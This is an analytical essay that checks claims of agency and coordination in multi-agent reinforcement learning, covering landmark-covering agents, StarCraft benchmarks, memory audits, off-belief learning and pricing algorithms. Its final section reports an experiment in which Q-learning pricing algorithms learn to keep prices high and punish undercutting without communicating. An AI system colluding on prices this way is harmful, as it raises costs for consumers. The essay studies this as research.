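In *Learning to Lead Themselves*, Kamthan (2025) trained three simulated agents to spread out over three landmarks without exchanging messages. His preprint presents them as an early form of "agentic AI", meaning agents that act independently, adaptively and proactively. The agents are meant to represent delivery drones, but in the simulation they are discs that slide around a flat square. They are simple enough that a reader can check most of his claims against how he built them.

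The task is *Simple Spread* from PettingZoo, a free library of test environments for multi-agent learning. The square runs from −1 to 1 in each direction, and an episode lasts 25 steps by default. At each step, every agent moves left, right, up or down, or stays put. All three lose points according to how far each landmark is from the nearest agent, so they do best with one agent on each landmark, but the task doesn't specify which agent should go to which landmark.

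Each agent has its own network, which takes in 18 numbers, passes them through one layer of 128 units and outputs a probability for each of the five actions. The agent picks its action at random according to these probabilities. Kamthan uses centralised training and decentralised execution, with a separate critic for each agent.

He counts an episode as a success if each landmark has a different agent within 0.10 of it. Over five training runs with different random seeds, the success rate was 91% ± 3.5%. In the other 9% or so, two agents competed for one landmark or an agent wavered without settling. He also tracked policy entropy, a measure of how random an agent's choices are:

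*H* = −Σ *p*(*a*) ln *p*(*a*)

The entropy of an agent's action choices is zero if the agent always picks the same action in a given situation, and ln 5 ≈ 1.61 if all five actions are equally likely. It fell from 1.58 to 0.406 during training.

### Kamthan's case for agency

Kamthan credits the agents with "autonomy in action", because each one acts on its own observations without central guidance. He also credits them with "autonomy in intention", because they developed preferences for particular landmarks and mostly kept out of one another's way, although nobody had assigned them roles. He takes the remaining entropy as a sign that they keep several workable plans open. He concludes that their behaviour is "more than raw reflex" but not deliberative planning.

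He also acknowledges that the agents don't plan over long horizons, reason about one another's beliefs or negotiate. They have no loop for reflecting on their actions and revising them, no goals beyond coverage and no tools. He describes them as reactive within an episode and memoryless across episodes.

He is right that the agents are autonomous in the weak sense. He is also right that they do more than follow reflexes, if a reflex is one fixed response to one trigger, because each move can depend on the positions of two teammates and three landmarks together. His claim about intention is harder to support.

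The trained policy is reactive by construction because the network has no memory. It also has very little capacity to deliberate, with only 3,077 adjustable numbers. It computes one round of weighted sums, sets the negative results to zero, and computes a second round. Unlike a chess program that searches from the current board, it has no stage at which it could try out different sequences of moves.

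The agents probably also receive less information than Kamthan thinks. He lists 18 numbers: an agent's own position (2) and velocity (2), the relative positions of the landmarks (6), and the relative positions (4) and velocities (4) of its two teammates. PettingZoo's documentation and source code also list 18, but the last four are slots for teammates' messages instead of their velocities. The code sets every agent to silent, and a copy of the underlying simulator published by OpenRL, another reinforcement-learning library, resets a silent agent's message to zeros at every step.

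If Kamthan used the standard environment, as his code suggests, four of the inputs are always zero. An agent can see where its teammates are but not which way they are moving, and it has no memory, so it can't work out their direction by comparing two observations. Kamthan's "on-the-fly negotiation" can therefore mean at most that each agent responds to where the others are at that moment.

### A simple rule that gives the same spread

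A handwritten rule can divide up landmarks in much the same way. For every landmark, each agent takes its own distance and subtracts its teammate's distance, then heads for the landmark where the result is smallest. Suppose two agents stand on a line at 0 and 10, with landmarks at 3 and 8:

| | Landmark at 3 | Landmark at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent at 0 | 3 − 7 = −4 | 8 − 2 = 6 |
| Agent at 10 | 7 − 3 = 4 | 2 − 8 = −6 |

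The agent at 0 goes to 3 and the agent at 10 goes to 8. Going to the nearest landmark would have worked here too, but it fails if the agents start at 0 and 4, because the landmark at 3 is the nearest one for both. Under the subtraction rule, the agent at 0 gets 2 for the landmark at 3 and 4 for the landmark at 8, so it goes to 3. The agent at 4 gets −2 and −4, so it leaves the landmark next to it and goes to 8, which an observer could easily mistake for consideration toward the other agent.

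A little algebra explains why the rule works. Call the agents A and B and the landmarks 1 and 2, and write *d*(A1) for A's distance to landmark 1. A prefers landmark 1 if

*d*(A1) − *d*(B1) < *d*(A2) − *d*(B2)

which is the same as

*d*(A1) + *d*(B2) < *d*(A2) + *d*(B1)

B prefers landmark 2 under exactly the same condition. So unless the two totals are equal, the agents pick different landmarks, and their choices give the least total travel, although neither calculates a total.

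The choice is also stable. As the agents move straight towards their landmarks, the total distance for that pairing shrinks by the full distance they cover, and the total for the other pairing can't shrink by more. Each agent decides afresh at every step but makes the same choice, so it seems to have committed to a target.

The rule fails when the totals are equal. If both agents stand at 5, each gets 2 − 2 = 0 for one landmark and 3 − 3 = 0 for the other. If they break the tie the same way, they move together and stay tied. With three agents, each could subtract the distance of whichever teammate is closest to the landmark. That separates them if each agent is the closest to exactly one landmark, but in some other layouts two agents go to the same place. Kamthan found this kind of contention in his failed episodes.

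A system with no memory, no plan and no record of who gets which landmark can therefore spread out reliably and occasionally get stuck, so neither behaviour is evidence of anything more. His networks may not compute this rule, though. The documentation of MPE2's *Simple Spread*, the currently maintained version of the task, also notes that agents can learn "locally-greedy covering policies" when they see only their nearest neighbours.

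Training also directly penalised the agents for getting too close to each other. Kamthan's reward formula contains only distances to landmarks, but he loads the environment with its default settings. With those settings, PettingZoo gives half the reward's weight to a penalty for each agent's own collisions, and it counts a collision whenever two agents' centres are less than 0.30 apart.

### Randomness is not a set of plans

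Kamthan's other figures count against his reading of the entropy. By the end of training, the most likely action had a probability of about 91–92%. Suppose it is 91.6% and the other four actions share the remaining 8.4% equally:

*H* = −0.916 ln 0.916 − 0.084 ln 0.021 ≈ 0.080 + 0.325 = 0.405

This is almost exactly the 0.406 he reports. An agent that hesitated between plans would produce a different figure. If it were evenly split between two directions in 17% of situations and certain in the rest, the probability of its top action would still average about 91.5%, but its entropy would be only 0.12. So his two figures fit one preferred move plus evenly spread noise, provided both are averages over the same situations.

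The noise probably comes from an entropy bonus in the training objective, which slightly rewards the policy for being random. Kamthan kept the bonus at the same strength throughout training and names it as the likely reason the entropy never reached zero. An agent also draws a new action at every step, with no memory of the previous one. It makes about two stray moves in a 25-step episode, whereas an alternative plan would need a run of moves towards a different landmark.

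Randomness can still help. If two tied agents each flip a coin, they step in different directions half the time, and the subtraction rule then separates them. Kamthan could check whether his agents benefit this way by making the frozen policies always take their most likely action. If the success rate fell, the randomness had been helping, probably by breaking ties.

### Favourite landmarks

The claim about intention rests mainly on the agents' stable preferences. If the landmarks are in the same places in every episode, the network can produce such a preference just by learning to move to a certain point, because it receives the agent's own position.

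Kamthan calls the landmarks "fixed" and "static" but doesn't make clear whether they stay in place only during an episode or from one episode to the next. The standard code gives them new random positions at the start of each episode, but one of his results suggests that his set-up differed in some way. His agents were 0.651 apart on average, while two random points in this square are about 1.04 apart on average. Agents that started at random positions and finished on randomly placed landmarks should have been about 1.04 apart on average at both the start and end of an episode. Landmarks that stayed in place across episodes and happened to be close together would explain the lower figure, though there are other possible explanations.

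Stable preferences can also arise when the landmarks move between episodes. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018), Matiisen, Labash and colleagues trained three memoryless networks on the same task with a different algorithm, and each agent came to favour one landmark. In one run, an agent covered landmark 3 in 99% of the successful episodes. Landmark 3 was the third landmark in the list of inputs, wherever it was located in that episode, so training had produced a convention about which agent covers which entry in the list.

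Matiisen and colleagues then replaced two of the agents with scripted ones that always went straight to a set landmark, leaving one landmark free. They called these agents "Sheldon", after a television character who insists on his own spot on the couch. The table shows how often the team covered all three landmarks in that training run when the free landmark was the remaining agent's favourite and when it was not. With the original three agents, the team did so in 48% of episodes.

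| Agent | Took its favourite in successful episodes with usual teammates | Team success, favourite free | Team success, second choice free | Team success, least favourite free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 65% | 42% | 3% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 28% | 2% |
| 3 | 99% | 78% | 5% | 2% |

An agent that aimed to cover whatever was still uncovered should have gone to the free landmark wherever it was in the list. When the free landmark was their favourite, these agents did even better than with their usual teammates, because the scripted partners reliably covered the other two. When it was their least favourite, they almost always failed. Saying that agent 3 "intends" to cover landmark 3 therefore adds nothing to the description of the convention.

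The extended journal version, *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022), reports averages over five runs. Agents covered all three landmarks in 55% of episodes when teamed with the partners they had trained with, and in 31% with scripted partners. When the experimenters shuffled the order of the agents in every training episode, so that no agent could rely on a fixed role, the rates were 43% with familiar partners and 40% with scripted ones. These agents depended much less on familiar partners, although they may also have been somewhat worse at working with them.

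The same study has the best evidence that such agents represent something about one another. Matiisen and colleagues trained probes to predict from an agent's internal activity which landmark a teammate would end up covering. In the 2022 results, the probes were right 55–80% of the time, against 33% by chance, and were more accurate than probes given only the raw observations. The researchers conclude that the agents model one another's intentions in a rudimentary way.

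That conclusion is reasonable if "intention" means only the landmark an agent will end up at. But the subtraction rule also uses a teammate's distance to every landmark, and a probe that could read those distances would often guess the teammate's destination correctly. The paper suggests that the probes may beat chance at the first step because the agent assumes that each teammate goes to its closest landmark.

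A network may also hold information it doesn't use. A blog post, *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent? (Part 1)*, describes two agents with memory choosing between three corridors. By the fifth step, a probe could usually predict from one agent's internal activity which corridor the other was heading for. Adding the corresponding pattern to the agent's activity slightly changed its next action but not its longer-run behaviour. The author thinks the probe may have found a pattern the policy doesn't use, so the failed intervention doesn't show that the agent ignores its partner's target.

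### Results that don't fit together

Kamthan gives two incompatible accounts of when the agents learn to coordinate. In his discussion of the training curve, they act almost at random for the first 200 episodes and improve sharply between episodes 200 and 500. In his evaluation, success rises from 45% to 85% within the first 25 episodes, and the training runs last only 100 episodes, so they end before the improvement in the first account begins.

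The starting figure of 45% is also surprising. A circle of radius 0.10 covers about 0.8% of the square, so three agents placed at random would have a different agent on every landmark about three times in a million. The average reward levels off at about −110 per episode, or −4.4 per step over 25 steps (about −1.5 per agent if that total adds up the three agents' rewards). This is also puzzling, because agents sitting on their landmarks should get rewards close to zero.

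For comparison, Matiisen and colleagues trained their agents for 100,000 episodes and reached a success rate of about 55%. They used a different algorithm and a different kind of action, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Still, the 91% rate after 100 episodes needs replication or a fuller account of the set-up. The argument about agency doesn't depend much on the exact rate, because a team that succeeds half the time also has to divide up the landmarks.

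### Experiments that would settle more

The easiest test would be to move the landmarks. An experimenter could freeze Kamthan's networks, put the landmarks in new places, and separately change their order in the list of inputs. If success collapsed after the move, the agents had learned locations, and if it collapsed after the reordering, they had learned a convention about the list. The subtraction rule would pass both tests, so passing them would show that the agents use observations flexibly, but not that they plan.

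Testing the agents with new partners would take almost as little work, because Kamthan already has five training runs and could build a team with agents from three of them. If these mixed teams covered the landmarks as well as the original ones, the agents would be responding to where their teammates are. That would rule out the possibility that "autonomy in intention" refers only to habits that fit together within a single team.

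Changing the reward would not affect the frozen networks, for the same reason that the trained mouse failed outcome devaluation. Retraining under a new reward could still show where the spacing comes from. MPE2 has a setting that removes the collision penalty, so an experimenter could train one set of teams with the penalty and another without it. If the teams trained without the penalty covered the landmarks equally well but bumped into each other more, the "avoidance" that Kamthan counts towards intention would come largely from the penalty.

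The most informative test would be to remove the agents' view of their teammates. MPE2 can limit how many teammates an agent sees and fills the gaps with zeros, but that would mislead a frozen network, because a relative position of zero means that the teammate is in the same place as the agent. Feeding in teammates' positions recorded in a different episode would be better. If success barely fell, each agent was going to its own landmark regardless of the others, and all the coordination had happened during training. A large fall would show that the agents adjust to one another as they move. Researchers have already measured how much the opposite change, giving the agents a memory, helps on this task.

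## Benchmark teams that succeed without observations or memory

Researchers can find out what a task demands by giving agents a memory and checking whether they do better, or by training them without their observations. A well-known 2022 experiment of the second kind used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), then a popular benchmark for learned teamwork.

### StarCraft battles with only a clock

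SMAC consists of 14 small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one soldier, has a limited field of view and cannot send messages to its teammates. The team fights an army run by the game's built-in program. Winning takes manoeuvres that look like teamwork, such as concentrating fire on one enemy at a time, or retreating so that enemies give chase without doing much damage. By 2022, trained teams were winning most of the battles almost every time.

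In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested whether a team needs to watch the battle. They trained open-loop policies, which received only the agent's identity and the time step number, and compared them with policies that received the usual observations as well. If a battle always starts in the same way and the same actions always have the same effects, an open-loop policy can do as well as any other, because the agents only have to play back a fixed winning sequence of moves.

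Many SMAC battles came close to this. Open-loop teams trained with the MAPPO algorithm matched sighted teams on at least four maps, including one with three stalkers and five zealots (two types of soldier) on each side. On others, such as eight marines against nine, they won often, but much less often than sighted teams. Ellis and colleagues also tried a second algorithm, QMIX, on the maps that MAPPO had not completely solved. Neither algorithm produced a good open-loop policy on four maps, including one where six soldiers have to block a narrow corridor against 24 attackers.

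The open-loop teams still received SMAC's list of the actions available to each agent at each moment. The list includes attacking an enemy only if that enemy is in range, so it carried information about which enemies were in range. Some of the teams' success may have come from this.

In a second experiment, Ellis and colleagues trained new networks to reproduce existing networks' estimates of how much reward a team would go on to earn, but with every feature of the battle hidden. For most of an episode, the typical error was only 5–10% of the average estimate, so knowing how far the battle had progressed was nearly enough to predict how well it would turn out.

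Ellis and colleagues responded with SMACv2, a redesigned benchmark in which soldier types and starting positions change at random between episodes and each type has its true sight and attack range. A fixed sequence of moves is useless to an agent that doesn't know in advance what kind of soldier it will control or where it will start. The open-loop teams failed to learn a good policy on any of the new maps, including those where teams with observations had high win rates. The standard maps still supply the list of available actions, so the list evidently doesn't help much once the starting conditions vary.

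They also built a harder variant, because the agents in the original battles could see so far that they mostly saw the same things. In the variant, only the first agent to spot an enemy is sure to see it for the rest of the episode. At the strictest setting, no other agent ever sees that enemy, and teams struggled to win even a modest share of battles. When all the agents could see the enemies in their range, teams came close to solving some of the same maps.

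The open-loop results are evidence about the maps more than about the teams that other researchers had trained on them. If an open-loop team can win a battle, then winning it doesn't require observations, but a team that had observations may still have used them. To find out whether a particular team does, an experimenter has to remove that team's observations after training. Even then, a fall in performance may only mean that the network wasn't trained on such inputs.

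### A guessing game that blind agents can win

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (multi-agent reinforcement learning), designed the Prediction Game, which should require agents to pay attention to one another. Four agents form a ring. At each step, an agent sees what its two neighbours did last, chooses an action, and guesses what each of the other three is choosing at that moment. The team shares a reward that depends only on how accurate the guesses are.

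Some agents had recurrent networks, and others had feed-forward networks, which have no memory and so give a reactive policy. Tessera and colleagues also trained a blind version of each, which received no information about its neighbours, its own past actions or the time step. The table shows how the teams scored with their training partners and when fixed programs replaced two of the four agents.

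| Agents | Usual partners | Two partners replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, sighted | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Feed-forward, sighted | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Recurrent, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Feed-forward, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind feed-forward agents receive input that never varies, so they must act and guess with the same probabilities at every step. They could only score 9.23 by settling, during training, on actions their teammates could predict, something like "I always play 2 and you always play 0". The choice of actions is purely a convention, since any other fixed set would have worked as well.

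The second column suggests that the sighted agents didn't use their observations to adapt to their partners. The replacement partners step through the available actions in a regular cycle, so a sighted agent could have watched them and adjusted its guesses. But the sighted recurrent agents scored about as well as the blind feed-forward ones, and the two confidence intervals overlap almost completely.

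The size of the drop is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't give the highest score a team could reach with two fixed partners. That maximum would be lower if the fixed programs earn nothing for guesses of their own. The comparison between blind and sighted agents doesn't have this problem, because both faced the same replacements.

Tessera and colleagues then trained new agents from scratch alongside two of these cycling partners. One such partner might play

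1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0

and then start again. It begins each episode at a random point, so the learners can't agree in advance on what it will do. This time the recurrent agents learned to predict well, the feed-forward agents did worse, and the blind agents failed to predict the fixed partners.

Memory helps here. If an agent sees only that its neighbour has just played 1, it can't tell whether that was the first 1 in the run or the last. If it guesses that the neighbour will repeat the move, it will be right two times in three. An agent that remembers the last few moves can count them and be right nearly every time.

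The networks had the same design in both experiments, so the first teams could have learned something better, but they ignored their partners because the game didn't require them to pay attention. The successful agents may still have learned something narrow. They could predict partners that move in cycles, but Tessera and colleagues don't report how the agents did with partners that follow other rules.

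### How often memory helps

In a much larger audit, *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, the same group (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) later trained teams on 37 scenarios from widely used benchmarks. A Dec-POMDP is the standard mathematical description of a team task in which each agent sees only part of the situation and must act on its own. The scenarios include simple movement and signalling tasks, battles modelled on SMAC, robots with a different agent controlling each part of the body, the kitchen game Overcooked and the card game Hanabi.

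Their first measure is the memory–reactive gap:

Δ = *J*(recurrent) − *J*(feed-forward)

*J* is a team's average return, where return is the total reward the team collects in an episode. For each comparison, the researchers trained ten pairs of teams, matched in everything except memory, and used a statistical test to check whether the recurrent team's advantage was consistent. The advantage was consistent in 16 of the 37 scenarios (43%). According to the paper, only these scenarios need memory for high returns.

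"Need" is a little too strong. When recurrent teams do no better than feed-forward ones, memory may be useless for the task, or the training may have failed to make use of it. A recurrent network can learn to ignore its internal state and behave like a feed-forward one, so the best recurrent policy can't be worse than the best feed-forward policy. Yet on one four-legged robot, the recurrent teams scored 1,028 points lower than the feed-forward teams. In Overcooked V2, whose designers deliberately hid information from the players, recurrent teams had no reliable advantage in any of the 11 kitchens and did worse in nine. Those deficits must come from the training, so 43% may understate how often memory could help.

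One of the 16 scenarios was *Simple Spread*, the landmark-covering task that Kamthan used for his simulated drones. Recurrent teams beat feed-forward ones on it by a median of 2.50 points. Kamthan's agents are still reactive, but the result counts against calling the task itself reactive, because a team can do reasonably well by responding to current positions and better by remembering something.

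Memory could produce this gap in more than one way. A recurrent agent could compare successive positions to work out how its teammates are moving, which the standard observations leave out. Its memory might also help it stick to a target after a near tie between targets. An experimenter could separate these explanations by adding the teammates' velocities to what the feed-forward agents observe. If the gap disappeared, the recurrent agents had mainly been using memory to estimate those velocities.

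Memory can even serve as a clock. The audit found a reliable memory advantage on all nine of its versions of the original SMAC maps. Two of these correspond to battles in which Ellis and colleagues' open-loop teams had matched sighted ones. The two findings may look contradictory, but an open-loop policy receives the time step, and an ordinary feed-forward policy doesn't. A recurrent network can keep count of the steps for itself. (The audit also used a separate reimplementation of the battles, which may differ in other ways.)

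### Measuring dependence between agents

The audit's other measures use mutual information, which expresses how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) ln [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))]

Suppose an agent goes left when it sees a red light and right when it sees a green one, and each light comes on half the time. The light and the action then share ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats of information. If the agent ignores the light, the fraction inside the logarithm is always 1, so the information is zero. I(*X*; *Y* | *Z*) is the information *X* adds about *Y* for someone who already knows *Z*.

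In the formulas below, the subscripts 1 and 2 refer to two agents, *o* is an agent's current observation, *a* is its current action, and *h* is what it observed and did before the current step. Tessera and colleagues use the network's internal state as a stand-in for *h* in recurrent agents and a window of recent steps in feed-forward agents.

- Observation–action relevance, I(*o*₁; *a*₁), is how well an agent's current observation predicts its action.
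- History–action relevance, I(*h*₁; *a*₁ | *o*₁), is how much the agent's past adds to that prediction.
- Private information flow, I(*h*₁, *o*₁; *a*₂ | *h*₂, *o*₂), is how much agent 1's information helps to predict agent 2's action once you know everything agent 2 has to go on.
- Action–action coupling, I(*a*₁; *a*₂ | *o*₁, *o*₂), is how much one agent's action helps to predict the other's at the same moment, once you know what both currently see.
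- Directed action information, (1/*T*) Σ I(*h*₁; *a*₂ | *h*₂), summed over the *T* steps of an episode, is how much agent 1's past helps to predict agent 2's next action beyond what agent 2's own past reveals.

Tessera and colleagues then divide each measure by the uncertainty about the action before the extra information arrives, to get a share between 0 and 1. With limited data, such estimates come out above zero even for unrelated quantities. The researchers therefore shuffle each agent's actions within every episode, repeat the calculation, and count a result only if the original value is higher than the average for the shuffled data. A scenario passes if any agent passes under any of the training methods. The table shows how many scenarios passed.

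| Benchmark | Memory helps | Private information flow | Action–action coupling | Directed action information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement and signalling tasks | 3 of 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Battles from SMAC | 9 of 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Battles in the style of SMACv2 | 3 of 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Robot bodies | 1 of 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked | 0 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Overcooked V2 | 0 of 11 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
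| All scenarios | 16 of 37 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

All 37 scenarios passed the test for history–action relevance. Tessera and colleagues conclude that trained agents always depend on history to some degree but often gain nothing from it. Only the movement and signalling tasks, which include *Simple Spread*, passed every test in every scenario.

### Perfect coordination with zero coupling

Action–action coupling sounds like a direct measure of coordination, but it has a limit that follows from its definition. Take two memoryless agents. Each one looks at its own observation and draws an action at random from the probabilities its policy assigns, and the two draws are independent. The probability of a particular pair of actions is then

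*p*(*a*₁, *a*₂ | *o*₁, *o*₂) = π₁(*a*₁ | *o*₁) × π₂(*a*₂ | *o*₂)

The coupling measure compares this joint probability with the product of the two separate probabilities. Here the joint probability equals that product for every pair of actions, so the fraction inside the logarithm is always 1 and the coupling is exactly zero.

This is true no matter how well the agents coordinate. Two agents that follow the handwritten subtraction rule for covering landmarks, with an occasional random step, will still divide up the landmarks, but their coupling will be zero. Their actions fit together because both depend on the same positions, and the measure removes everything the positions explain.

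Two agents can also have high coupling without responding to each other at all, even though agents that constantly adjust to each other can have low coupling. Suppose two recurrent agents have learned to count steps, and both go left on odd steps and right on even ones, whatever they see. If you pool the steps of an episode, each agent goes left half the time, but they always go the same way. The coupling is ln 2, the largest value possible with two equally common actions, because both agents follow the same timetable.

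Some of the audit's other numbers may also be unreliable for a similar reason. A feed-forward agent's action depends only on its current observation, so its true history–action relevance is zero. Yet on the four-legged robot, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.31 for feed-forward teams and only 0.02 and 0.01 for recurrent teams. This is probably because the data aren't enough to determine exactly how the current observation maps to the action, so recent observations, which are similar to the current one, still help predict the action. Shuffling the actions doesn't correct for this, because it also destroys the link between the action and the current observation.

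Private information flow has the same problem in a more general form. If each agent makes its own random draws, once you know everything agent 2 has seen and done, nothing agent 1 knows can improve your prediction of agent 2's next action. The true value is therefore zero for every such team, with or without memory. Tessera and colleagues take the increase from one of five kitchens in Overcooked to nine of 11 in Overcooked V2 as evidence that the measure works, because the newer version deliberately hides information. The estimates may well reflect a real feature of the kitchens, but it can't be the quantity in the formula.

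Even the simplest measure, the information between observation and action, varies widely between papers. In Hanabi, the group's 2025 paper reported it as 69% of the theoretical maximum, while the 2026 audit reported 10% to 14% of the actual uncertainty about the action. The actual uncertainty can't exceed the maximum, so the same estimate should have given a larger percentage in the audit. The two papers trained separate teams, which could explain some of the difference, but a gap this wide suggests that the results depend heavily on the estimation method.

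Directed action information is a sounder measure because it leaves out agent 2's current observation. A memoryless agent that steps aside when it sees a teammate approaching will score above zero, as it should. But two agents about to meet the same enemy will also score above zero if agent 1 sees it first, even if agent 2 would have acted the same way alone. The audit's rule for this measure describes a positive result as genuine causal influence, although the paper acknowledges elsewhere that its measures show statistical dependence, not causation. Showing influence would require changing what agent 1 does and checking whether agent 2 then acts differently.

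These doubts don't affect the 43% figure, which is based on the teams' scores. History–action relevance passed in every case, so it never changed the conclusion about whether memory helps.

Tessera and colleagues also ran a test based on the teams' behaviour instead of an estimate of information. They added random noise to everything that trained feed-forward teams observed. Performance on *Simple Spread* fell considerably, and by more than on a related signalling task, so memoryless teams on *Simple Spread* do use what they see. But the noise affected observations of both landmarks and teammates, so the result doesn't show that the agents were watching one another.

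### Training without arbitrary conventions

Replacing partners exposes a convention after it has formed. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) presents a training method that prevents arbitrary conventions from forming.

Hu and colleagues' main test was Hanabi, in which players see one another's cards but not their own. A team scores up to 25 points by playing cards of each colour in the right order, and players can spend a limited supply of tokens on hints about the colour or number of a partner's cards. If your partner tells you that a card is green, the rules guarantee that it is. They call this grounded information. If you have both agreed to mention colour only when a card is safe to play, the same hint also means "play it now", a convention that a stranger wouldn't understand.

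Off-belief learning separates what an agent assumes about the past from what it assumes about the future:

1. Start with a policy π₀ that chooses its actions completely at random.
2. Work out what the hidden cards might be, on the assumption that every past action came from π₀. A random player is equally likely to give any available hint, whatever its own cards are, so a hint conveys only its literal content.
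3. Choose the action with the best expected result, on the assumption that everyone will follow the new policy, π₁, from now on.

In symbols, the value of an agent's position after it has observed the history *h* is

*V*(*h*) = Σ *P*(*s* | *h*, π₀) *V*^π₁(*s*)

where *s* is a possible course of the game so far, including the hidden cards. The probabilities come from the random policy and the values from the new one. The method gets its name from this mismatch, since the agent's beliefs assume a way of playing that nobody is using.

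In one small game, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, but the light has no built-in meaning. She can also give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet. Either player can end the game for a small fixed reward. Teams trained in the ordinary way learn to use the light and earn 10 points. But some teams learn that "on" means cat and others that it means dog, so when Hu and colleagues paired an Alice with a Bob from another training run, the pair lost 10 points about half the time. With off-belief learning, Alice removes the barrier, and any pair earns 10 − 5 = 5 points.

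The results in Hanabi show the same trade-off. The table gives average scores for two-player games. SAD and Other-Play are earlier training methods, and Other-Play was already designed to rule out conventions that depend on interchangeable labels, such as card colours. The last column gives scores for play with a network trained to imitate recorded human games.

| Method | Partner from the same run | Partner from another run | Imitator of human play |
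|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

SAD is an example of how little success with familiar partners can show. Its agents play almost perfectly together, but their scores collapse when they play with agents that had the same training from a different starting point. Level 1 of off-belief learning scores about three points lower than SAD with familiar partners, but its score hardly drops when the partner changes. Each higher level repeats the procedure with the previous level's policy as the new π₀. A level 2 agent, for instance, assumes that its partner's past hints were sensible, so it can infer more from them. This brings conventions back, but they should develop in the same order in every training run.

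Hu and colleagues prove that the method has a single solution for a given π₀, but the proof applies only to games in which players take turns. If two players must make matching choices at the same moment, both choices are equally good and the method doesn't select between them. The two robots choosing between charging bays and the agents covering landmarks have the same problem. A designer can avoid it by treating simultaneous moves as if the agents made them one after another without seeing each other's choices, though the resulting policy may depend on which agent goes first.

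Agents can also succeed with partners from another training run without adapting to them. Two agents trained by off-belief learning work well together because they have learned nearly the same policy, so neither needs to learn anything about the other. Partners trained by a different method are a harder test, and even the level 4 agents lost about seven points when they played with the imitator of human games. Hu and colleagues note that people, unlike agents trained by their method, can adjust to each other and introduce new conventions during a game.

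## Pricing algorithms that keep prices high without communicating

The agents in the teams described so far shared a reward, so they had no reason to work against one another, but competing firms do. If two shops charge the same high price, either one can win customers by charging slightly less, and economists usually expect this to push prices down. If pricing programs keep prices high anyway, without exchanging messages, one possible explanation is that they have worked out that a price war would hurt them both. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiment on this question.

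### Two firms with a table each

They simulated two firms that set their prices at the same moment, period after period. Each unit costs 1 to make, and firm 1's sales depend on both prices:

*q*₁ = exp(4(2 − *p*₁)) / [exp(4(2 − *p*₁)) + exp(4(2 − *p*₂)) + 1]

The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy from neither firm. Firm 1's profit is (*p*₁ − 1) × *q*₁. The competitive price is 1.47. If both firms charge it, each earns 0.223, and neither could earn more in a single period by changing only its own price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.925, and each firm would earn 0.338. The algorithms could choose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97.

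Each firm used Q-learning, the model-free method that Daw, Niv and Dayan connected with habits in animals. The actions are prices, and the situation consists of the two prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices, there are 15 × 15 = 225 situations, and the algorithm stores a value for each price in each situation, or 3,375 values in total. The discount factor is 0.95. At period *t* the algorithm picks a price at random with probability exp(−*βt*), and otherwise charges the price with the highest value. In the main experiment, this probability was 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million.

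Economists call this a one-period memory. But if last period's prices count as what the firm currently observes, the trained table is a reactive policy. You could replace the values with the best price for each of the 225 situations and get the same behaviour.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. A session ended when the best price in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 periods, which typically took hundreds of thousands of periods and sometimes several million. They then measured how far profits had risen from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

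Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Δ was between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning settings, and 85% in the main experiment. It fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

High profits could mean that the algorithms had failed to learn how to compete, so Calvano and colleagues also tested conditions in which punishment can't work. Profit gains were only modest when the algorithms couldn't see past prices or gave little weight to later profits. At a discount factor of 0.35, the profit gain (Δ) was 16%, and the spacing of the 15 available prices could account for about 12% by itself. (Δ rose slightly again as the discount factor approached zero, which Calvano and colleagues attribute to a side effect on the speed of learning.) The high prices therefore depended on the algorithms both observing past prices and giving weight to later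 profits.

### Forcing one firm to cut its price

To look for punishment directly, Calvano and colleagues waited until prices had settled. They then made one firm switch for a single period to the price that would earn it the most in that period. Both firms then went back to following their tables.

The other firm lowered its price in the next period, and both then returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. For example, when both firms had been charging 1.78, the other firm dropped to about 1.54. The firm forced to cut its price lost 3–4% of its discounted profits on average, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small forced cut, both firms' prices fell even lower in the next period before recovering. Calvano and colleagues argue that this overshooting is consistent with punishment but not with a system drifting back to its resting point.

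A simple example shows why such a response deters undercutting. Suppose each firm earns 10 per period while both prices are high. A firm that undercuts earns 15 once, and then both firms charge low prices and earn 5 each for good. With a discount factor of 0.95:

- staying high is worth 10 + 0.95 × 10 + 0.95² × 10 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.95) = 200;
- undercutting is worth 15 + 0.95 × 5 / (1 − 0.95) = 15 + 95 = 110.

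The low prices don't have to last forever to deter undercutting. A firm that undercuts gains 5 at once. One period of low prices then costs it 0.95 × 5 = 4.75, which is not quite enough to deter it, but two periods cost 9.26, which is enough. If the discount factor is below 0.5, even a permanent price war costs the firm less than it gains by undercutting, so short-sighted firms should end up competing.

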